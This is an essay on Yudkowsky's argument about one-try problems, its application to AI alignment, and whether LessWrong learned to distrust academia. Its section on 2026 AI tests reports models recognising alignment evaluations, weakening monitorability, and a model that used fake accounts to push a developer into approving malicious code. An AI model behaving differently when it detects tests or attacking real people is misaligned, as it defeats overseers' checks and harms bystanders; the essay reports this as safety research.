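Yudkowsky writes in a closing aside that a disconfirming result sometimes looks like this: "Your entire species has just been wiped out!" He adds that the theorist must then give up the theory, earns praise for recanting, and may try another hypothesis next time. Only this aside describes a one-try problem, in which the first decisive test also does irreversible harm if the answer is wrong. In the cryonics example, by contrast, people lose by waiting for the test.

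Spelled out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Science is reliable because researchers test their answers and correct the ones that fail.
2. For some problems, testing a wrong answer destroys the chance to correct it.
3. So people must get the answers to those problems right before the test.
4. Careful reasoning from probability theory can make people reliable enough to do so.
5. So they should reason that way and not wait for Science.

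The fourth step doesn't follow from the first three, because people may need a method that nobody has, just as a patient may need a cure that nobody has. Yudkowsky's own warning about one error in a hundred steps is a good reason for doubt, especially since he says a mistake in Science wastes a couple of decades at worst. If each of a hundred independent steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 90%, each step would need about a 99.9% chance of being right.

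These figures are rough, since some mistakes don't affect the conclusion and an argument may have several independent lines of support. If colleagues catch nine errors in ten, the chance that all hundred steps hold rises from 37% to about 90%. But that improvement comes from criticism, one of the main things the institution of science provides.

Another response to the first three steps is not to run the test. Seeing that the test is dangerous takes much less knowledge than finding a design that would pass it.

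### Rehearsals

Nobody can correct a fatal mistake after the decisive test, but engineers often succeed at the first attempt without relying on long chains of pure reasoning. They first test and correct parts, models and less dangerous versions. A crash on the Moon would have killed the Apollo 11 astronauts, but by July 1969 robotic Surveyor craft had landed there and shown that the ground would bear a lander's weight. An uncrewed lunar module had flown in Earth orbit, and the crew of Apollo 9 had flown another there. The crew of Apollo 10 had then taken a third to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface, which left only the final descent untried.

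Rehearsals help only if they resemble the real event in the respects that matter. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, but engineers had not tested it on the new rocket's flight path. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so a number grew too large for the space the program had set aside for it. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. The engineers could find the fault and launch again, which isn't possible when a problem allows only one try.

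### The argument applied to AI

Yudkowsky's most important one-try problem is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Alignment means making such a system pursue the goals its makers intend, and Yudkowsky holds that people must get it right on the "first critical try", when a system first becomes able to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He set out the argument in 2022 in "A List of Lethalities", and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) now publishes a revised version as *AGI Ruin*.

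Yudkowsky expects that researchers would find simple methods that solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He compares this to the early decades of neural networks, when most researchers used a fragile function called a sigmoid. They later discovered that a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, works far better. On the first critical try, he says, everyone will still be using the equivalent of sigmoids. He also sets a low standard for success and would accept a powerful, useful system with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

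Yudkowsky agrees that researchers can learn from weaker systems, but he doubts that the lessons will apply to stronger ones. Researchers can't observe whether a system would overpower its makers until it is able to. A smarter system may behave well to deceive them. He reasons that if this kind of deception appears about midway among the alignment problems of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), about half of those problems will appear only after it. Researchers could try to produce the problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on the stronger system.

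Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that alignment has to be right on the first critical try. But he thinks people can learn from experiments and failures before then, and says Yudkowsky often conflates having one critical try with being unable to learn beforehand. Christiano expects developers to keep training AI as its abilities increase gradually rather than in one leap. He also thinks researchers can study deception in advance. Solving it would let them work on the problems it would have hidden, and if they can't solve it, they lose anyway.

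Still, Christiano concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures won't force them to solve it in time. People will therefore have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. He concludes that this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically.

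Christiano also calls Yudkowsky's reasoning about how training carries over to new conditions too sloppy to support conclusions several steps away, which is the hundred-step problem again. He adds that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists would be mistaken about the Higgs boson. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* judges Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's, but not by a huge margin, and recalls that Christiano apparently lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

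Even with gradual progress, there is still a first critical try. However small the steps, some system will be the first that could take control if it tried, and all earlier tests will have been on systems that couldn't. But small steps make the last test before that point much more like the real event, as they did for Apollo. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mostly about how much changes at the last step.

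In 2025 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares restated the case for general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a blog post with the same title, Aaronson recalls that around 2008 he, like most computer scientists, thought such worries were comically premature. AI systems have since shown some of the behaviour Yudkowsky warned about, including lying. This is evidence of Yudkowsky's foresight and a reason not to wait for a field to agree. It also supports Christiano's case, because the lying appeared in systems too weak to wipe anyone out, where researchers can study it.

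Other critics reject the premise of a single critical try. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society because methods, applications and adoption advance at different speeds. It also calls the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. If the essay is right, society will probably meet the dangers gradually and have time to correct mistakes. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the prediction of slow adoption and objects to labelling some risks speculative and then giving them low priority.

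Recent measurements give the critics little support on the speed of the technology itself. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. This doesn't show how quickly society will adopt the technology, but a system could become dangerous inside the company that built it before it is widely adopted.

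### What tests of AI systems showed in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely in its models, partly because of its experience with earlier ones. This argument is a form of the engineering reply. Anthropic also lists limitations much like Yudkowsky's objections, namely that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

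Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR, using only the company's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This favours Yudkowsky, since limited capabilities stop being a reason for reassurance as the models get stronger, which may happen soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

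Some of the best evidence of safety comes only after release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered an earlier model, says the reviewers would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. For a model that could cause a catastrophe, such evidence would come too late.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a problem with tests before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that help monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected.

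This too favours Yudkowsky. Suppose a safe model passes every test, and a dangerous one misbehaves half the time except in tests it detects, where it always behaves well. If the dangerous model never detected a test, each pass would halve the odds of danger. If it detects 96% of tests, it passes 98% of all tests, and halving the odds takes about 34 passes. If it detects every test, no number of passes helps. Safe and dangerous models then produce the same test results, just as collapse and many-worlds predict the same experimental results, and only the prior can separate the two possibilities.

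Real models may not adapt so thoroughly. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong user cheema (2026) cites audits in which Anthropic looked at the internal states of its models. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, those states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness improved or worsened behaviour. Still, such audits could help, because two models that behave identically in tests may differ internally.

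Failed tests are more informative than passed ones. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code, according to the news site XenoSpectrum (*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model thinks it is in a simulation.

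The incident supports Christiano's view, because a dangerous tendency appeared while people could still do something about it. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' greater awareness of being tested.

### Building agreement faster

A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence accepts that science is slower than a perfect Bayesian, and slower than some far-sighted individuals. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. The post compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are good Bayesian evidence. But its author doesn't want governments to relax their demand for scientific evidence, because relaxing it would be more likely to lead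 to vaccine bans than to thoughtful rules for AI. The author proposes that researchers build a consensus on AI risk as fast as AI develops, through experiments, arguments from agreed facts, and records of whose predictions come true.

This would keep the safeguards of science and shorten the delay. But it depends on measurement keeping up, and the post describes a case where it didn't. In a randomised trial, METR found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make software developers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their usual tasks without AI.

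Even so, one person's private judgement can't solve a one-try problem that threatens everyone. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. He says that restraint by all the powerful developers only delays this, unless progress in computer hardware and software stops worldwide. So someone who correctly concludes that the experiment is too dangerous must still persuade the people who might run it, and those people have more reason to trust evidence they can check than someone else's prior.

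## Did these posts teach LessWrong to distrust academia?

LessWrong's members will struggle to persuade AI developers or governments if those people see them as cranks who look down on experts, as some people do. In the Slate Star Codex post *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, a prominent LessWrong writer, describes a typical complaint that rationalists, as members of the community call themselves, want to reject the academic system and teach themselves everything. Alexander thinks such complaints mix basic mistakes with fair criticisms that rationalists had already made of earlier versions of their own ideas. Some critics trace this attitude toward academia to Yudkowsky's posts about science.

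### What Yudkowsky wrote about scientists

During the series, a reader called poke objected that scientists do learn to come up with good hypotheses, even if the textbook account of their method leaves this out. Yudkowsky answered in *Do Scientists Already Know This Stuff?* (2008). He admitted he had never gone through a scientific apprenticeship, but he saw professional scientists making the mistakes he had made at eighteen and inferred that nobody had warned them either.

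Yudkowsky's example is the physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks that quantum gravity causes consciousness. The idea implies that neurons use quantum superpositions to process information and that no computer simulation could reproduce what a neuron does. These implications make it testable, so Penrose met the standard that scientists learn. Yudkowsky objects that the idea, even if true, wouldn't help anyone understand why red looks the way it does. He doubts that any thesis adviser warns students against explanations of this kind. He thinks that graduate students mostly learn some statistics and the standard techniques of an established field, and that a few great scientists pass on more but can't put it into words.

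The evidence for this is weak. Yudkowsky was guessing about graduate schools he hadn't attended, and he repeatedly writes "I doubt" and "as far as I can tell". Penrose is also a poor example, since most physicists had similar training and don't share his theory. It's plausible that few doctoral programmes teach people to reason from sparse evidence, but a survey of what they teach would be better evidence than one physicist's unusual belief. The post also isn't especially hostile. Yudkowsky thinks science couldn't get done if it demanded much more of the average scientist.

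In the more sweeping *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science*, Yudkowsky writes that nobody begins to grow as a rationalist until they lose their emotional trust in the sanity of the people around them. He says a surprising number of the rationalist friends who told him about their childhoods had escaped from a cult or grown up with a mentally ill parent. He also distrusts his own method, because Bayesian reasoning has no elderly mentors, nobody can apply the formal mathematics, and people don't know whether their own priors are any good. In a postscript, he says he found a flaw in the post's reasoning and left it in, in case readers thought his advice made them safe.

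A careful reader of this argument wouldn't simply trust their own judgment over the professors'. Yudkowsky says elsewhere in the series that casual opinions don't beat professional work. LessWrong's wiki entry *No Safe Defense* (2012) recommends trusting authorities exactly as far as a rational look at the evidence warrants, which few academics would dispute.

But Robin Hanson warned in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that losing trust in other people's sanity produces a "high variance response", in which some people become more rational and others fall deeper into delusion. The experience is therefore common among both the most rational people and the most irrational. Yudkowsky had looked only at friends who turned out well, so he couldn't tell from them how many people with similar childhoods turned out badly.

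Peter Turney, the philosopher of science who had objected to Yudkowsky's picture of the field, proposed doubting everything, "but one at a time, not all at once". He compared understanding the world to patching a sinking ship, where nobody can start again. Another reader recalled Hanson's similar advice that people with a radical project should be conventional about everything else. LessWrong's members took up many-worlds, cryonics and the danger of AI together, so anyone who thought one of these absurd had a reason to dismiss the rest.

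### Replacing science or overruling it

In 2021 LessWrong members were still arguing about whether Yudkowsky had wanted to replace science as an institution or only to let individuals overrule it. Defenders of the broader reading argued that if Bayesian reasoning reliably gives individuals better answers, professional scientists should adopt it, and if it doesn't, individuals shouldn't use it to overrule them. Defenders of the narrower reading replied that a method may suit some people and not others, and may work for one person but not for a group.

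The posts support the narrower reading. Yudkowsky did not want Aumann to forget about experiments. In *Do Scientists Already Know This Stuff?* he leaves science's lax social standard in place and compares it to the law on smoking, since saying that cigarettes should be legal is different from telling someone to smoke one. But the other side also had a point. If the method works only for some people, people need a way to find out whether it works for them, and they can't rely on feeling sure, because those who are bad at it feel sure too.

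LessWrong writers showed this habit of overruling institutions during the Covid pandemic, when they often disagreed with health authorities. One of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, explains in *On Bounded Distrust* that he did much of his weekly writing about Covid to work out whom to trust and how much. He holds that no institution always tells the truth, but that all of them follow rules, and that breaking some of those rules would harm an institution so much that outsiders can learn a good deal from what it is willing to say. Distrusting institutions to different degrees in this way requires paying close attention to them.

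### Hallquist and Alexander

In 2015 the blogger Topher Hallquist, who had written for LessWrong, published a long article in which he called the community "against scientific rationality" and accused it of crackpot tendencies. Alexander replied in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), which quotes much of the article.

Hallquist was willing to suppose that an ideal reasoner wouldn't need the rules of science, but people aren't ideal reasoners. He compared dropping the rules to abolishing the police because Superman could do their job if he existed. Most people are safe because they live in a peaceful society, not because they fight well. Similarly, science may be the only way for ordinary people to make progress on hard questions, precisely because it is a system of social rules. Hallquist thought it strange to complain, as Yudkowsky's fictional teacher does,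 that physicists took thirty years on a problem, unless one has a faster method. Progress usually requires becoming an expert first, and he thought that a cell biologist gets far more from knowing about cells than from probability theory.

Hallquist backed this up with four cases of what he saw as Yudkowsky's overconfidence. Alexander also finds Yudkowsky overconfident "a lot of the time", but he thought Hallquist had misrepresented Yudkowsky. On many-worlds, Hallquist said that Yudkowsky should have sent readers to look at other views. Yudkowsky had told them to check a textbook or ask a physicist they trusted. On consciousness, Hallquist accused him of withholding a solution from review, based on a line in an author's note to his Harry Potter fan fiction. Alexander replied that Yudkowsky had published at least half a million words of his opinions and had debated the philosopher David Chalmers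 in the comments on a post criticising Chalmers. On cryonics, Hallquist said Yudkowsky was sure it would work. Yudkowsky had put the chance that the core technology works at 80–90%, but he also said that the companies must survive and that humanity must last long enough to revive anyone. Alexander filled in those figures with his own guesses and got 90% × 75% × 10%, or just under 7%.

Hallquist's argument held up better in the fourth case, diet. Yudkowsky had written that nutrition scientists killed millions of people by ignoring their own evidence, and had cited the journalist Gary Taubes, who blames refined carbohydrates for obesity. Alexander judged about half of Taubes's claims wrong, a quarter right but already well known, and a quarter right and neglected. He argued that suspicion of the official guidelines was not absurd, since leading nutrition researchers had since abandoned the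 old advice to limit fat, but he agreed that Taubes's main theory had failed. Yudkowsky later conceded that he had been badly wrong to endorse it. One LessWrong reader, Calorion, quoted that concession in disbelief because he or she still thought Taubes had a point.

Alexander also complained that Hallquist had judged a whole community by one author. Diet again complicates the complaint, because in an earlier LessWrong comment Hallquist had named other members who cited Taubes and remembered a review on Alexander's old blog that partly praised Taubes. Hallquist doubted that he would have heard of Taubes without LessWrong. Yudkowsky's influence has also lasted. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, still call him the "central figure" of the AI safety community, though they are hardly neutral, since they published the essay to answer people who say their company's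 work will destroy the world.

Alexander's main defence is that clear thinking is a difficult skill that nobody teaches. People who want to build rockets study for years, yet everyone expects doctors and scientists to pick up clear thinking while they learn something else. He calls the Sequences "a cry for textbooks". In his own work, two of the best psychiatrists in his state gave him opposite answers to the same questions, and each assured him that the research obviously supported their answer. His patients couldn't wait fifty years for better studies. Advice to listen to the experts didn't help him once he was the expert, so he wanted better tools for experts rather than permission to defy them.

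He also gives an example of the conflict between Science and Bayes that doesn't involve quantum mechanics. An unusually careful analysis of many parapsychology experiments found evidence of psychic powers with a p-value below 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The p-value is the probability of getting results at least that strong by chance if no such powers exist. This should settle the matter by the usual standards, but hardly anyone is convinced, because psychic powers would need complicated new laws of nature. Their prior probability is therefore tiny, and undetected flaws in the experiments are a likelier explanation.

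This is a better illustration than many-worlds, since most people already accept the conclusion. For the same reason, it gives nobody grounds to distrust academics, most of whom reached that conclusion independently of Yudkowsky. It also doesn't answer Hallquist's Superman argument, which depends on whether ordinary people can learn the skill well enough to rely on it. In Slate Star Codex's *The Craft And The Codex* (2018), Alexander reported that many rationalists felt they had made the least progress on the art of rationality. AI alignment, by contrast, had become a developing scientific field.

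### Thought experiments

A related charge is that rationalists prefer armchair reasoning to data. One version confuses two meanings of "rationalism". A blogger at Almost Diamonds rejected rationalism in favour of empiricism, and Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Why I Am Not Rene Descartes* (2014) that LessWrong's rationalists do not follow the philosophical school of the same name. LessWrong's wiki page *Criticisms of the rationalist movement* lists the charge and describes it as refuted by Alexander.

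The charge is harder to dismiss when it comes from Mark Friedenbach, who ran a twice-monthly reading group on the book edition of the Sequences. He quit the group and the forum in 2015 with a post titled *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*. While looking for contrasting views to show the group, he had come to think that philosophers of future technology made more serious mistakes than engineers did. For instance, they argue that people can't predict a superintelligence, just as a chimpanzee can't predict a person. Friedenbach replied that an analogy doesn't show under what conditions it holds, and that physicists reason well about eleven-dimensional space without being able to picture it. He thought the posts on quantum physics and AI drew definite conclusions from thought experiments alone, and that readers picked up the habit. His model of good practice was asteroid research, in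 which scientists built telescopes to find asteroids' orbits, sent probes to learn their composition and fired projectiles to measure the damage an impact could do.

One member answered that the asteroid comparison is itself an argument by analogy, and that people who insist on experiments may end up studying whatever is easiest to test. Friedenbach then clarified that a thought experiment can show people that they are confused, but it isn't evidence and shouldn't change what they believe. Einstein's example counts against that rule, since he rightly gave up his draft theory of gravity after redoing a calculation, without any new measurement. But Friedenbach also allowed that thinking can expose an inconsistency, or implications of data that someone hasn't fully taken in, which covers Einstein's case. His remaining objection is to confidence in a long argument that nobody has checked against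 data. He wanted researchers to run experiments on how AI systems form goals and how well people can contain them. Laboratories and government institutes now do a good deal of such work, and LessWrong members argue over the results.

### Has overruling the experts worked?

Gregory Lewis, who argues for deferring to experts, summarises Yudkowsky's position in the discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He says it requires experts to be wrong fairly often in ways that a reasonable outsider could improve on, and outsiders to recognise reliably when this has happened. Lewis calls himself a radical on the question. In a debate with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, he said people should always move their views towards an idealised expert consensus (*Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka trusting experts*).

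Recognising the experts' mistakes is hard for the same reason that most positive mammograms are false alarms. Suppose experts are right about 90 questions in 100. An outsider spots eight of their ten mistakes but also wrongly doubts a fifth of their correct answers, or 18. He dissents 26 times and is right eight times, or 31%. To be right more often than not, he would have to wrongly doubt fewer than eight of the 90 correct answers, or fewer than one in eleven.

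Yudkowsky's central example of successful dissent comes from his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He had concluded from reading economists' blogs that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was costing the country trillions of dollars. New leaders then changed the policy, and he reported that real output, which had been trending downward, grew by 2.3%. But Japan's economy had grown by about 4% in 2010, stood still in 2011, the year of the earthquake and tsunami, and grown by more than 1% in 2012. Growth almost stopped again in 2014, after a rise in the sales tax. He may still have been right about the policy, but the figures are weak evidence for that. He was also siding with some economists against others, which is easier to justify than overruling all of them.

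Yudkowsky's record in philosophy is mixed. He argued that Chalmers's view leaves consciousness with no effect on what people do, but Chalmers had tried to show that this was not quite his position. Yudkowsky's work on decision theory has been better received. The Journal of Philosophy, one of the field's leading journals, published a defence of it by his colleague Nate Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein.

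AI matters most, because many people defer to Yudkowsky about it. Ben Garfinkel reviewed his record for such people in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Garfinkel later clarified his main complaint, that nobody in the early and mid-2000s could reasonably have been very confident that AI would leap suddenly to overwhelming ability, because the people who expected this hadn't yet dealt with many possible counterarguments. He also wrote that he would qualify or drop another example after readers showed him an interpretation more favourable to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky deserves credit for worrying about AI so early, but being right about which problem would matter doesn't make his probabilities reliable. To judge those, one would need to compare his dated predictions on disputed questions with what specialists expected at the time.

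### Other sources of distrust

Even if LessWrong's members trust academics too little, they may not have learned it from the posts about science. In *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, listed academic work that agrees with the Sequences or anticipates them. For example, Yudkowsky's conclusion about free will is a standard one in philosophy, and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already published a decision algorithm much like his. Readers couldn't see this because Yudkowsky gave few citations and preferred to work out philosophy for himself. This worried Muehlhauser, who expected them to overrate Yudkowsky's originality and to have trouble finding the related literature. Such readers will neglect academics even if they don't distrust them.

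The comments on Muehlhauser's post include a clear example of what the critics dislike. A member called Thrasymachus complained that LessWrong treats free will as a solved problem although specialists remain divided. Another member answered that he would rather go by informed people with an IQ over 130 who also choose only one box in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle on which most LessWrong members disagree with most decision theorists. People can't learn much from experts they choose for already agreeing with them.

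Other members behaved differently. Under the same post, some advised mentioning Oxford and the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman when introducing LessWrong to strangers. The member who answered Friedenbach had skipped the quantum physics posts, preferring to learn the subject from somebody who researches it full-time. In *Trusting Expert Consensus*, published on LessWrong, Hallquist argues that when experts nearly all agree, their view should almost always outweigh any other evidence a non-expert has.

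Many of the forum's first members also arrived with unorthodox opinions. According to LessWrong's wiki, the founders recruited partly from SL4, a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits. People who took superhuman AI seriously in those years found little interest in it at universities, and didn't need Yudkowsky's posts to conclude that academics could overlook something important. He probably gave such people an argument for distrust they already felt more often than he made them distrustful. Comparing readers' opinions before and after they read the posts would test this better than either side's testimony.

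Academics themselves later gave people reasons to distrust academia. In 2015 a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies and found a statistically significant effect in only 36% of the replications, compared with 97% of the originals. Yudkowsky's posts on bias rely heavily on academic psychology, including research on priming, in which a passing cue is supposed to change how people think or act. Many of the best-known priming results have since failed to replicate, so his readers trusted academics too much on that subject.
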